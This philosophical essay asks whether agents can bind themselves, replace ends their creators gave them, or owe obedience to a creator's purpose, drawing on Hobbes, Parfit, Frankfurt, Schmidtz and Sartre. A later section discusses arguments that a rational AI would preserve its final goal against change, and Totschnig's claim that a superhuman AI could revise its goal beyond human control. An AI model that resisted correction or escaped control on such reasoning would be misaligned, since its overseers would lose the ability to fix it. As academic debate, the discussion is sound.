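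Conner and Norman report a study in which intentions predicted behaviour much better when they stayed stable (0.60) than when they shifted (0.27). In another study, intentions to eat healthily better predicted changes in people's diets six years later if those intentions had stayed the same for six months. We would expect these results if an intention has to last until the time to act. But the researchers did not assign people to have stable intentions, and people whose lives change little may be more predictable in every respect.

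People are also more likely to do what they intend if they decide in advance when and how to act. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer distinguishes a goal intention, such as "I want to eat more fruit", from an implementation intention, such as "If I am looking for a snack, then I will eat an apple first." According to *If-then planning* (Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer, 2021), an implementation intention makes the situation easier to notice and links it to the response, so that the person starts to act almost automatically.

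Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, combined 94 independent tests and found that if-then plans had an effect of *d* = 0.65 on whether people achieved their goals. The tests included more than 8,000 participants (Gollwitzer and Oettingen, 2011). The 0.65 effect is larger than Webb and Sheeran's 0.36, but it measures something different, which is how much it helps to add a plan to a goal. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2025), in *The when and how of planning*, reviewed 642 tests and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on whether researchers measured thoughts, feelings or behaviour. Plans worked better when people put them in if-then form, rehearsed them and were highly motivated.

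The benefit also varies with the behaviour. Cooke (2022), in *The effect of forming implementation intentions on alcohol consumption*, cites an average effect of 0.59 on health-related behaviour, but an earlier meta-analysis found an effect of only 0.31 on drinking. Cooke criticises that meta-analysis for combining different measures of drinking, so the 0.31 figure is imprecise.

Bieleke and colleagues describe three experiments, with 240 students in all, that tested whether people can still back out of an if-then plan if it makes their response automatic. The students had to pick a matching card on a screen as quickly as possible. One correct card always appeared before the others, so choosing it was quickest, but it came with a penalty. Some students had only the goal of being quick, while others also had an if-then plan for responding to a matching card.

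When the penalty was having to press the space bar repeatedly, students with only a goal chose the early card less often over time (73.4% in the first quarter of the experiment and 63.4% in the last), while those with a plan kept choosing it (73.8% and 76.6%). When the penalty was losing money, both groups chose it less often, but the planners' rate fell further (from 72.1% to 30.5%) than the other group's (from 59.9% to 39.0%). The planners could evidently still stop when their plan began to cost them money, though these were short tasks with small stakes, unlike ten years of medical training.

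## Whether an agent can put itself under an obligation

If Nora drops her resolution to study, she may be weak-willed, but she has not obviously wronged anybody. If she had promised her father that she would qualify and then spent her fees on a car, she would have wronged him. Philosophers disagree about whether making the same promise only to herself would oblige her to keep it, or would just be a very firm decision.

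The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* distinguishes duties that people owe *to* themselves from duties that merely concern them. If someone promises a friend that she will stop wearing tacky hats, the duty concerns what she wears, but she owes it to the friend. Nora's promise to her father would likewise create a duty that concerns her own career but that she owes to him. The disputed case is a duty that she owes to herself.

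### The argument from release

In chapter 26 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argues that a sovereign is not subject to the civil laws, because he can repeal any law that troubles him. "He is free, that can be free when he will," Hobbes writes, and he concludes that nobody can be bound to himself. Marcus Singer used similar reasoning against all moral duties to oneself in *On Duties to Oneself* (1959). Applied to promises, the argument goes as follows:

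1. If one person owes another a duty, the second can release the first from it.
2. In a promise to oneself, the two are the same person.
3. So she can release herself whenever she likes.
4. A duty does not bind a person who can release herself from it whenever she likes.
5. So a promise to oneself does not bind.

The first step fits ordinary promises, since Nora's father could tell her to forget her promise. Singer thought people who say they have promised themselves something are using a figure of speech to express their determination.

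Some cases of owing oneself something are hard to treat as figures of speech. *Promises to the Self* (Habib 2009) mentions an army paymaster who owes herself her own pay as straightforwardly as she owes another soldier his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another of Habib's cases, in which a sales manager promises $100 to whoever on her team sells the most next week, including herself. If she wins, she seems to owe herself $100. These cases show that one person can be on both sides of a debt. But the paymaster's duty comes from the army, and the manager also made her promise to other people, whereas Nora has to create the duty by herself.

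### Which step to reject

The most popular reply among moral philosophers rejects the first step. Followers of Kant often distinguish duties the other party can waive, such as those under a contract, from duties nobody can waive, such as respecting people because they matter. Duties to oneself could then be of the second kind. This doesn't help Nora, because promises are a standard example of the first kind. Muñoz notes in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* that Margaret Paton and Alison Hills, who defend duties to oneself in this way, accept that promises to oneself do not bind.

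Connie Rosati rejects the fourth step. If Nora's father could release her from her promise at any moment, we would still say that it bound her until he did. Rosati thinks we should say the same when Nora can release herself. G. A. Cohen made this point against Hobbes, arguing that a law that covers the sovereign binds him until he repeals it. Habib also seems to reject the fourth step. He points out that most churches have duties that only the clergy bear, and that most also let their clergy leave the priesthood. A priest who is free to resign still has those duties until he does.

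In *Promising Ourselves, Promising Others*, Jorah Dannenberg defends self-promises using Nietzsche's idea of a "memory of the will", by which a person stays faithful to what she earlier willed. If this is what makes a self-promise binding, the fourth step is again the one to reject, because a person who can release herself from a promise can still have something to stay faithful to.

Muñoz extends Rosati's reply to duties to oneself in general. He also translates Hobbes's principle into deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, where ◊*p* means that *p* is permissible:

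◊◊*p* → ◊*p*

Under this principle, if it is permissible to make something permissible, then it is already permissible. In his counterexample, you may ask your neighbour Carol to lend you her bicycle, and you may ride it to work if she agrees, but not before. The example refutes the general principle, but it is less helpful about promises to oneself, because the permission depends on another person, who can refuse.

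Muñoz takes more seriously the objection that a duty one can waive gives one no reason to comply with it. He holds that a reason against doing something must still count against it if one does it. Suppose Nora promises herself that she will study on Friday, and she can waive the promise just by deciding to go out. The promise then counts against going out only if she stays in, so it gives her no reason to stay in. Muñoz accepts this result and denies that every duty gives a reason. If he has promised to drive a friend home from the airport, and the friend would happily release him, he thinks he has a duty to do it but no reason to, since he could just as well phone and ask to be released.

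Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, replies that the driver is released from his duty to the friend only if he phones first, not simply by failing to turn up. Schaab also argues that blame would make no sense if a duty gave no reason to act. In his example, a painter called Francis destroys his masterpiece because his brother has ridiculed it, and afterwards blames himself. If destroying the painting also released Francis from his duty to preserve it, then the duty never gave him a reason to preserve it, and it is hard to see what he could blame himself for.

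Schaab is right that a duty which disappears whenever someone acts against it is hardly worth having. A defender of self-promises therefore needs to revise the third step by showing that releasing oneself takes more than a change of mind. Yuliya Kanygina, in *Duties to Oneself and Their Alleged Incoherence* (2021), argues that the release has to be autonomous. In her example, a medical student injects himself with an experimental drug in a fit of bravado, while a leading scientist does so after carefully weighing the risk. Kanygina holds that only the scientist has released herself from the duty not to harm herself.

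Schaab thinks people owe such duties to themselves in a particular role, and can waive them only for motives available in that role. A philosopher who owes it to himself to finish a paper cannot release himself because he wants to play video games, since he does not want this *as a philosopher*. Schaab also rejects the fourth step. Paul Schofield compared a person who can waive her own duties to a detainee with the keys to her own handcuffs. Schaab replies that the handcuffs still restrain the detainee to some extent, and that releasing oneself from a duty is usually harder than turning a key.

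Baehni (2023) explains that Schofield also uses roles, but to show that a person may be unable to use the power of release. Someone deciding whether to grade philosophy papers or go to the chess club cannot, as a philosopher, waive the duty to go, because he could waive it only as a chess player. But he is both, and he can take up either point of view in the course of an evening. Nora could also find a motive that suits her role as a student, such as that she learns better after a night off.

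On Kanygina's view, Nora's promise to herself would still bind her when Friday's invitation came, but not if she carefully decided two years later that medicine was a mistake. This seems about right for a promise that concerns nobody else. The promise then binds her in much the same circumstances in which a sensible person would keep a resolution anyway. Unlike with a resolution, though, if she breaks the promise on a whim, she has let herself down and can reasonably feel guilty.

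### The young Russian

One can also reject the argument's second step by treating a person at different times as if she were different people. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes a nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and regard her husband as only his later self.

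Years later, the husband, now middle-aged and cynical, asks his wife to revoke the document and says he releases her from her promise.

If he is the same person, he can release her. Parfit says most of us believe that a person of sound mind can always waive a commitment made to him. He can't when something clouds his judgement. A smoker who has made you promise never to give him cigarettes, for example, can't release you by begging for one. But the husband has only changed his mind about politics. His wife may still refuse her consent because she thinks the peasants should have the land, but she no longer owes it to him to refuse.

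If he is in the relevant sense another person, he cannot release her, because she made her promise to somebody else. Parfit thinks that what matters in a person's survival is connections of memory, character and intention, which can be stronger or weaker. When they are weak enough, we may speak of successive selves, much as historians divide Russia's history into the Empire and the Soviet Union. The wife's promise is then like a promise to a man who has since died to help his children. The young man she loved and married is no longer there to release her, and she would betray that young man if she did what her husband now asks.

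The young man has not necessarily obliged the older man to do anything. The wife made the promise, and the document constrains the older man from outside, like Ulysses's ropes. Parfit also considers someone who says "I, and all my later selves, shall help you", and finds it plausible to reply that a person can bind only his present self.

So treating the younger and older man as two people does not show that a self-promise can bind. If they are the same person, he can release himself from the promise. If they are different people, the older man cannot release himself on the younger man's behalf, but he is not bound either, because he never promised anything. A defender of self-promises does better to treat them as one person and argue, as Kanygina does, that he needs good grounds to release himself.

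The older man may also have a complaint of his own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schofield uses the Russian as an example of someone who owes it to himself not to hamstring his future choices. On Schofield's view, a person in the present owes this duty to himself in the future. A young smoker has to consider what she could justifiably demand of herself once she is ill, and she can't waive that demand now because she doesn't yet see things from that point of view. Bernard Williams noticed a similar consequence of Parfit's theory when he reviewed *Reasons and Persons* (1984) in the London Review of Books. He observed that if our later selves are rather like other people, imprudence is immoral.

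Muñoz objects that Schofield's duties would forbid reasonable trade-offs. For example, they would make it wrong for a patient to have their wisdom teeth out, because the patient cannot yet consent from the point of view of their future self in the dentist's chair. Schofield replies that he has not said how much harm people may do to their future selves. But Schaab points out that Schofield would have to let us impose far more on ourselves than we may impose on strangers, and would then need to explain the difference.

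### Earlier selves and creators

The young Russian resembles a creator in some ways. Like Nora's parents, he has a plan for someone who will have ideas of his own, and he arranges for the plan to hold even if those ideas conflict with it. Parfit compares later selves to children. He says that most of us think our commitments do not bind our children, and that someone who accepts his theory may be more inclined to think the same about later selves.

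People planning for their later selves and parents planning for a child also influence whom they are planning for. Kanygina gives the example of Bob, who can decide at fifteen to take up exercise and will see things differently at sixty if he does. We cannot simply ask what he would want at sixty, because that depends partly on what he decides at fifteen. Parents influence their children's values in the same way, and the child would not exist without their decision to have one.

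The comparison fails because the older Russian once held the intention himself. He can remember signing the document and why he signed it, and his wife can fairly ask why he changed his mind. Nora never intended to run the farm, so she has no earlier decision to explain. If the Russian is the same person throughout, he also agreed to the arrangement, whereas nobody could have asked Nora to agree before she was conceived.

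Creators, unlike earlier selves, are usually still around to release someone from an obligation. If Nora owed it to her father to run the farm, he could release her when she is twenty-five by telling her to forget about it. The young Russian can't do the same for the man he becomes.

### Whether deciding creates a reason

An agent that cannot oblige itself might still give itself a *reason* by deciding. Suppose Nora decides to drive home over the mountain pass during an ice storm, although the valley road is safe and just as quick. If her decision were a reason to take the pass, she would have improved the case for a foolish act just by deciding on it. This is Bratman's objection to bootstrapping in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). A defender could reply that the new reason is very small and that the ice easily outweighs it. But if the two routes were nearly equal, even a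 small reason could make the slightly worse one the right choice because Nora had decided on it.

John Broome agrees in *Are Intentions Reasons?* (2001) that intending to do something gives no reason to do it. He can still explain why Nora would be irrational if she intended to cross the pass, believed that she needed snow chains, and did not intend to fit them. Rationality requires the following of her:

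(if she intends the end and believes the means necessary, she intends the means)

The requirement applies to the whole conditional. Nora can satisfy it by fitting the chains or by giving up the crossing, and it gives her no reason to prefer the first. If it applied only to the second half of the conditional, she *ought* to intend to fit the chains because she intends to cross, and a foolish plan would justify every step needed to carry it out.

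Decisions change people's reasons indirectly. Once Nora has paid a deposit on a flat near the hospital and told her friends she is coming, she has new reasons to go. But these reasons come from the deposit and her friends' expectations, not from the decision itself, and she would have them even if she had paid the deposit by mistake.

### Decisions that exclude reasons

Joseph Raz gives decisions a larger role in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975). In one of his examples, a friend offers Ann a complicated investment late in the evening, and she has to accept or refuse by midnight. She refuses because she is too tired to trust her judgement, not because she thinks the investment is bad. Raz calls her tiredness an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons.

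Raz thinks that people who have made a decision treat it both as a reason to do what they decided and as an exclusionary reason. They regard the matter as closed and do not act on considerations that would have counted while it was open, though important new information can reopen it. Holton, by contrast, thinks a resolution is a reason not to reconsider. On Raz's view, Nora can think about Friday's party as much as she likes without violating an exclusionary reason, as long as she does not act on those thoughts by going.

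The bootstrapping objection applies to exclusion too. If deciding to cross the pass gave Nora a good reason not to act on the fact that it was icy, her foolish decision would have removed the main objection to it. Raz's view is more plausible if a decision excludes other reasons only when the agent had good grounds to stop deliberating, as Ann did. Nora may have such grounds when she chooses medicine after a year of thought, because she could go on comparing careers for ever. Her decision then gives her a reason not to keep reviewing a reasonable choice, but it can't make an unreasonable choice reasonable.

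### When the other reasons run out

In *Grounding Practical Normativity* (2013), Ruth Chang accepts that people cannot make a foolish act right by willing it, but argues that they can create reasons when their other reasons do not settle what to do. Suppose Nora qualifies as a doctor and has to choose between surgery and general practice. Neither seems better, and they don't seem exactly equal either, because a slightly higher salary for surgeons would not decide the question. Chang calls such options "on a par". Nora could pick one at random, or she could commit herself to surgery. Chang holds that if Nora commits herself, the things surgery offers would give her reasons they did not give her before.

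This view avoids the objection from the mountain pass example. The ice already gives Nora decisive reason to take the valley road, so her will cannot create a reason there. The view also explains why two physicians with the same talents and opportunities may have most reason to lead different lives.

A critic can object that Nora could commit herself to surgery on Monday and general practice on Tuesday. If Monday's commitment is a reason against switching, but she can withdraw it at will, Hobbes's problem returns. Chang can answer, as Rosati did, that the commitment gives Nora a reason until she withdraws it. That explains why Nora should take the surgical post on Monday afternoon, but not what would be wrong with withdrawing the commitment that evening. She may lose money and her colleagues' trust if she does, but those are ordinary reasons against withdrawing it.

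## Whether an agent can replace the ends it was given

To replace a creator's purpose, an agent has to change its *final ends*, the things it pursues for their own sake. A physician who commits herself to surgery has only chosen between two ways of practising medicine. Suppose that at fifteen Nora cares about the farm for its own sake, as her parents hoped. If she decides the farm should keep sheep instead of cows, she has changed the means but kept the end. She changes the end only if she stops caring about the farm for its own sake and comes to care about something else.

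It is hard to see how she could choose to do this for a reason. She can compare two breeds of sheep by asking which is better for the farm, but she can't use that question to decide whether to care about the farm. If she asks which life would help more people, she relies on a concern for others that she already has. She may well have got it from her parents, who used to wake her at night to help with sick calves. So either she has no standard and her choice is arbitrary, or she has a standard that comes from ends she did not choose.

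Some philosophers conclude that reason has no part in choosing ends. Fehige, in *Instrumentalism*, defines this doctrine as the view that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends cannot. If it is true, Nora could still lose one end and acquire another, as people lose their taste for sweets, but the change would be neither rational nor irrational.

### Strawson's regress

Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, uses a similar difficulty to argue that nobody is ultimately responsible for anything. His argument runs roughly as follows:

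1. When a person acts for a reason, what she does depends on what she is like mentally.
2. So to be truly responsible for what she does, she must be truly responsible for what she is like, at least in some respects.
3. For that, she must have consciously chosen to be like that, and succeeded in becoming so.
4. She could make this choice only by relying on principles she already had, such as preferences, values and ideals. Call these P₁.
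5. She must then be responsible for having P₁, so she must have chosen P₁ too.
6. To choose P₁ she needed earlier principles, P₂, and to choose P₂ she needed P₃, and so on.
7. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for what she does.

Strawson uses "true responsibility" to mean the kind that would at least make sense of the idea that someone could justly go to hell. He denies that chance can make anyone responsible in this way. If a random event in Nora's brain had turned her towards medicine, she would have been lucky or unlucky, but no more responsible. He also considers a self that is separate from a person's character and decides independently of it. That self would still decide as it did because of what *it* was like, so the regress would start again.

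Like the demand for self-creation that List rejected, the argument applies just as much to a child whose parents had no plan for her. Strawson accepts that people can change themselves in certain respects, though he says North Americans tend to exaggerate this. He denies that they can do it in a way that makes them ultimately responsible for the result. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, questions this denial, arguing that common sense partly supports and partly contradicts the demand for self-creation.

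Replacing an end requires much less than creating oneself. A farmer who inherits a herd of cows can breed from it until none of the original animals remains. The new herd descends from the old one, but it may be a different breed and give different milk. If ends can change in this way, Nora could have inherited everything she started with and still acquire final ends that nobody gave her.

### Frankfurt on what we want to want

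Harry Frankfurt's account, first published in 1971, explains how a person can reject a desire she still has. Besides wanting to do things, people want to be moved by some of their desires rather than others. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants to take a drug, but he also wants to refrain, and he wants to be moved by the second desire. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say that the force moving him was not his own. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who may have the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which of them moves him.

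Nora may feel drawn to the farm every spring and still want that desire not to determine how she lives. On this account, she inherited the desire to farm and perhaps also the desire to heal, but she changes which of them she endorses.

But her higher-order desires also have a source. Her parents could have taught her to be ashamed of wanting to leave, so that she would endorse her desire to stay on the farm and reject her desire to go into medicine, as the addict rejects his desire for the drug. If she needs a third-order desire to decide whether to trust that shame, a regress like Strawson's begins.

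Frankfurt's later work stops the regress at things a person cannot help caring about. In his 2004 lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, he calls these "volitional necessities" and holds that they provide us with ends. Suppose Nora inherits the farm and decides to sell it to a quarry company. With the contract in front of her, she discovers that she cannot will herself to sign it. She is physically able to sign, and she doesn't wish she cared less about the farm.

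Frankfurt accepts that an agent needs a standard it already has in order to choose its ends, but not that it must have chosen that standard. In a passage Schmidtz quotes, Frankfurt says that a person can consider what his final ends should be only if his will is already fixed in certain respects, though it need not be fixed unalterably.

This is a believable account of how people deliberate, but a creator could take advantage of it. If Nora's parents wanted their purpose to last, they would try to make the farm something she could not help caring about. The purpose might then feel more her own than anything else in her life. She could not replace it just by deciding to, though she might find at forty that she no longer cared about the farm.

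### Korsgaard on becoming one agent

Christine Korsgaard, who commented on Frankfurt's lectures, starts from what it takes to be an agent. If Nora always acted on her strongest desire at the moment, her desires would produce her movements, but it would be hard to say that *she* had decided anything. To act as one agent, she needs principles for choosing which desires to act on. *Agency and Responsibility* explains that Korsgaard takes these principles from Kant. The hypothetical imperative requires an agent to take the means to its ends, and the categorical imperative requires it to act only on principles it could will as laws for everyone. An individual makes herself into an agent by following these principles.

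Suppose Nora's parents conceived her to farm, and she considers the principle "I will do whatever my parents conceived me to do". She could hardly will this as a law for everyone, because a child conceived to pick pockets would then have to pick pockets. She can therefore reject the principle, though she may still farm for some other reason. She inherits her desires and her place in the family, but she can change whether they count as reasons for her.

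This gives Korsgaard an answer to the regress. Nora does not need earlier principles, P₂, to choose the two imperatives, because she cannot act at all without those imperatives. This raises the question of who makes Nora into an agent before she is one. Korsgaard compares her to a living thing, which keeps itself alive by doing things only a living thing can do.

*Agency and Responsibility* objects that using this theory as a foundation for morality would create serious problems. One is that if people become agents by following moral principles, someone who ignores those principles seems to be less than an agent, which makes him difficult to blame for what he does. The theory also doesn't adequately explain where new ends come from. The categorical imperative rules out a life of picking pockets, but it permits both farming and medicine, and the hypothetical imperative applies only once Nora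 has an end.

### Schmidtz on finding a career

*Choosing Ends* (Schmidtz 2008) explains how ordinary reasoning about means could alone give someone a reason to acquire a new final end. Schmidtz starts with the example of going for a two-mile run. If he runs just to be out running, the run is a final end. If he runs to stay healthy, it is an instrumental end. If he runs because he wants some exercise, it is a constitutive end, because running *is* a way of exercising and not just something that leads to it.

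He then adds maieutic ends, named after the Greek word for midwifery. These are ends that a person achieves by coming to have other ends. His example is Kate, who as a teenager has no idea what to do with her life but wants to do something:

1. Kate has the end of settling on a career, but no particular career in mind.
2. She considers what she could do. She enjoys playing jazz guitar, but her friends find her playing intolerable, so it would never satisfy her wish to be good at what she does. She has a talent for medicine.
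3. She chooses surgery, and this achieves her end of settling on a career.
4. She no longer has to pursue that end, because she has achieved it.
5. She grows into the work and comes to pursue surgery for its own sake.

Kate's reason for *choosing* surgery was different from her reason for *pursuing* it. If she had become a surgeon only for the prestige and then stopped wanting prestige, she would have lost her reason to operate. But she loses nothing when her teenage wish to settle on a career disappears, because she has fulfilled it. Schmidtz says something similar about his own writing. He developed his love of it partly because good things happen to academics who love to write, but he expects he would still want to write after retiring.

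Schmidtz argues that Kate need not still be pursuing surgery as a means of having a career, because people can value something without pursuing it. He values his car while it is parked on a hill, but he would pursue it only if the brake failed. Kate likewise still values having a career, but she would have to look for one again only if she gave up surgery.

Schmidtz also tries to explain where the wish for a career comes from. He treats it as one form of a more general end, finding something to live for. Having something to live for helps people survive, and biology gives us the desire to survive. Once Kate has a career in surgery, however, she wants to survive partly so that she can operate. Each end in the circle now has a reason behind it, including survival, the end she started with. Schmidtz compares her starting point to a launching pad, which a rocket needs but leaves behind.

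Kate inherits her wish to survive, her wish to be competent, and a culture in which surgery is a career, but she changes the end she lives for. This shows how an agent can use old ends to acquire a new one that no longer depends on them, though it doesn't make Kate ultimately responsible in Strawson's sense. The same reasoning could have led her to keep an end that someone else chose for her. A daughter who settles on her parents' farm may find the work absorbing, be good at it, and have as complete a circle of reasons as Kate.

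Schmidtz thinks such a daughter is at some disadvantage, because people have less of a psychological push to grow into choices that others make for them. He says habit and the wish to make sense of one's own decisions do not work in the same way for those choices. This is plausible, but he does not test it, and many children do grow into a family trade.

### Why a rational machine might keep its goal

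Engineers usually give a machine its goal deliberately, and they can state it far more exactly than parents can state what they want for a child. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, describes an argument that such a machine would never replace its goal. He attributes it to several writers on the future of AI, including Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, and calls it the finality argument:

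1. A rational agent judges every action by its current final goal.
2. Changing that goal is itself an action.
3. An agent that stops pursuing a goal is less likely to achieve it.
4. So a rational agent will not change its final goal.

Suppose a robot's final goal is to keep as many hens alive as possible, and it discovers that it can rewrite its program to care about the vegetable garden instead. It has 100 hens, and expects 95 to survive the winter if it keeps its goal and 60 if it doesn't. After the change, it would judge the result by the state of the garden. But it has to decide before the change, when only the hens matter to it, so it leaves its program alone.

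Bostrom's best-known illustration is an AI whose makers tell it to produce paper clips. It improves itself until it is far more intelligent than any human, but it keeps that goal and converts the universe into paper clips. Those who accept the argument also find some hope in it, because a machine that started with the goal of serving humanity would keep that goal too.

An agent can sometimes serve a goal by giving it up. Suppose a neighbour with a better henhouse offers to guard the hens forever if the robot comes to care about his cabbages, and the robot expects 99 hens to survive if it accepts. Its present goal then gives it a reason to change. Similarly, Kate's end of settling on a career gives her a reason to acquire a new final end. So the argument shows only that a rational agent keeps its final goal unless changing it would serve something the agent already wants.

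An obvious objection is that people do change their final ends. Defenders of the argument reply that evolution left human beings with a jumble of drives and no single final goal, so people act on different drives at different times. Totschnig accepts that this is true of some people some of the time but does not think it explains every case.

### Totschnig's reply

Totschnig's own objection is that an agent's goal is not separate from its understanding of the world. One reason is that the goal's meaning depends on that understanding. In an example he takes from Steve Petersen, an AI that makes paper clips has used up all the paper and everybody who could clip it. The AI might conclude that the bent wires it is still making no longer count as paper clips, in which case it would have no reason to make them.

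Petersen thought an engineer might avoid the problem by specifying an alloy, a shape and a size. Totschnig answers that even technical terms depend on theories that could turn out to be wrong. A metre, for instance, is defined as the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. He asks what we would do if someone gave us a goal stated in terms of phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed burning things gave off. We would have to decide whether to give up or work out what that person would have wanted if they had known more chemistry.

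This is a good reason to expect surprises from a machine that learns, but a machine can interpret its maker's purpose in a surprising way without replacing it. If a man's wife puts a discontinued brand of butter on his shopping list, he has to guess what she would want instead. Even if he guesses badly, he is still doing her shopping. Totschnig says that for practical purposes we should treat a machine's reinterpretation of its goal as the machine deciding what its goal will be. That seems right for predicting what the machine will do, but not for determining whose purpose it is pursuing.

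His second point is that whether an agent considers a goal *valid* also depends on what it understands. A machine with a general understanding of the world would know what goals are, and that an agent has reason to pursue a goal only if some value supports it. It would then ask what value supports its own goal and, if it found none, adopt one supported by values it recognised. Totschnig concludes that we need not fear an AI that endlessly makes paper clips, but also that we cannot hope for a superhuman AI that stays under our control.

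This would be replacement in the full sense, but the argument doesn't show that an agent that understands a value will come to care about it. A con artist may understand why people value honesty and use that understanding to cheat them. The robot could likewise read the philosophy of value, agree that nothing in the universe requires anyone to protect hens, and go on protecting them. Totschnig has to show that recognising a lack of justification would move the robot to stop.

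### Where new desires come from

*Artificial superintelligence and its limits* argues that beliefs alone could not lead an agent to replace the ends it was given. It compares beliefs to a map and desires to destinations. A better map makes a destination easier to reach, but it can't provide one. Nora can check her belief that it is raining by looking out of the window, but nothing she sees there can show her that a wish for rain is wrong. An agent can therefore learn new beliefs by itself, but it can get a new desire only from desires it already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.

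A hungry rabbit that believes there is lettuce nearby derives a desire to eat the lettuce. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess, wants only a winning arrangement of pieces on a digital board. It can derive from this a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but never a desire to make paper clips, or even to find people to play against. The paper concludes that a machine with such narrow desires cannot turn itself into a general agent, however intelligent it becomes. To do that, it would need what the paper calls productive desires, which can guide behaviour in many situations.

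Evolution looks like a counterexample, since it produced animals with very general desires from organisms with narrow ones. The paper replies that selection pressure was a kind of outside programmer. This is a fair reply, but it makes "outside influence" a very broad category. The AlphaZero example is also weak evidence about the language-model agents researchers now test, which people can instruct to do many different things.

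Even if every new desire comes from an earlier one, an agent may still be able to replace its ends. Kate, for example, derived her desire to be a surgeon from her desire to settle on a career, and the new desire outlasted the old one. The paper's argument therefore limits which ends an agent can reach from a given starting point, but doesn't show that it must keep the ends it started with. AlphaZero can reach almost no new ends, while an agent that wanted something worth living for could reach ends very different from the one it started with.

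These writers disagree about the premise that understanding alone cannot give an agent a new final end or remove an old one. Bostrom accepts it. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* relies on much the same premise, although it rejects Bostrom's suggestion that general agency might emerge spontaneously in a narrow machine. Totschnig denies the premise but has not shown that it is false. One can accept it, though, without believing that a machine must keep its first goal forever. An agent with several ends, one of which is to have ends worth having, can use what it learns to revise any of the others. Most people seem to be agents of this kind. Whether a machine is one depends on what its makers or its training gave it to start with.

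### Which changes are the agent's own doing

Suppose Nora cares about the farm for its own sake at fifteen and about medicine at nineteen. She may have changed by reflecting on why the farm mattered so much, realising that she was mostly afraid of disappointing her father, and deciding that this was a poor reason to spend her life there. In that case the change is her own doing, because her judgement produced it. Strawson would point out that she judged by standards she had not chosen, but that is true of every judgement anyone makes.

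She may instead have changed through experience. She took a summer job as a hospital porter for the money, and by September she cared more about the patients than about the harvest, without having decided to. Schmidtz sees nothing wrong with acquiring an end this way, and people come to love each other in much the same way. Her conduct led to the change, but she did not aim at it. The change becomes more fully her doing if she later asks whether to go on caring about medicine and keeps the end because she thinks it worth having.

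However, her later approval isn't always good evidence. Schmidtz describes a chess grandmaster who is completely satisfied with his life, partly because his devotion to chess has weakened his ability to care about anything else. We would trust his approval more if he could still see what was good about other lives.

Outside interference is a different case. If psychologists had given Nora a passion for medicine overnight, as they gave Sally the values of a murderer, she might wholeheartedly approve of it the next morning. But her approval could not make the change hers, because the psychologists would have produced it along with the passion. Her upbringing also came from outside, but it gave her the values and judgement with which she could later assess it, and it did not displace any she already had.

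An agent can also ask other people to change it. A smoker who takes a drug to get rid of her craving relies on a chemist, but the decision to lose the craving is hers. Likewise, if a machine examined its goal, found it pointless and asked engineers to change it, the change would be at least partly its own, whereas if they retrained it without its involvement, the new goal would be their doing.

The uncle's robot is harder to classify. Suppose it went on blocking Nora's father after the hens were safe in a neighbour's barn, and tests showed that it now guarded the path for its own sake and not just from habit. Experience would then have given it a new final end, one that the uncle never intended. But if the robot had no way to ask whether the path was worth guarding, its end changed without the robot replacing it in the way that Nora can replace hers.

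## Whether a creator's purpose has authority over the person created

Nora's father may accept that she can replace the end he gave her and still think she ought to have kept it. Suppose he shows her a letter he wrote the year before her birth, saying that he and his wife are going to have a child so that somebody will run the farm. She now knows exactly what her creators made her for. If their purpose has authority over her, it gives her a reason to run the farm even though she can reject it.

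Nora may have other reasons to run the farm. Her father has a bad back, the farm has been in the family for a century, and she promised at sixteen to take it over. We can test whether her parents' purpose adds another reason by comparing her with a brother, Tom, whom they conceived by accident but raised the same way. Tom made the same promise, so he shares all these reasons. If a creator's purpose has authority, Nora has a further reason to farm that Tom lacks.

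### Sartre's paper-knife

In *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, the French philosopher Sartre (1946) begins with the example of a paper-knife. The artisan who makes one already knows what it is, what it is for, and how to produce it. Sartre calls these ideas and methods the knife's essence, so its essence comes before its existence. He thinks people usually imagine God as a superior artisan who makes human beings to fit an idea he already has of them.

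According to Sartre, eighteenth-century atheists gave up God but kept the idea of a human nature that every person exemplifies. He considers this inconsistent because, if there is no God, nobody had an idea of human beings before they existed. A human being therefore exists first and becomes something definite only through what she does.

This argument assumes that there is no God, so it does not settle whether God's purpose binds a believer. It also does not cover creators like Nora's parents, who had a definite idea of her before she existed. Yet Sartre claims at the end of the lecture that even God's existence would make no difference, and his remarks about Abraham suggest why. When an angel orders Abraham to sacrifice his son, Abraham has to decide whether it is an angel and whether the order is meant for him. Even an order he accepts may need interpreting. One of Sartre's pupils could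 not decide whether to join the Free French in England or stay with his mother, who lived only for him, and the instruction to love his neighbour did not settle which neighbour to put first.

These are difficulties in finding out what a creator wants, and a clear enough letter would remove them. Nora, unlike a paper-knife, would still have to decide what to do about the letter. But having to decide doesn't show that her parents' purpose lacks authority, since a driver also has to decide whether to stop at a red light, even though she ought to stop.

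### Whether it is insulting to be for something

Kurt Baier argued in his 1957 lecture *The Meaning of Life* that God would degrade people by assigning them a purpose. He distinguished the purpose a person has in doing something, such as sitting an examination, from the purpose of a thing, such as a barn. If a guest at a garden party asks a man in livery what his purpose is, Baier says, the guest insults him by treating him like a gadget or a domestic animal.

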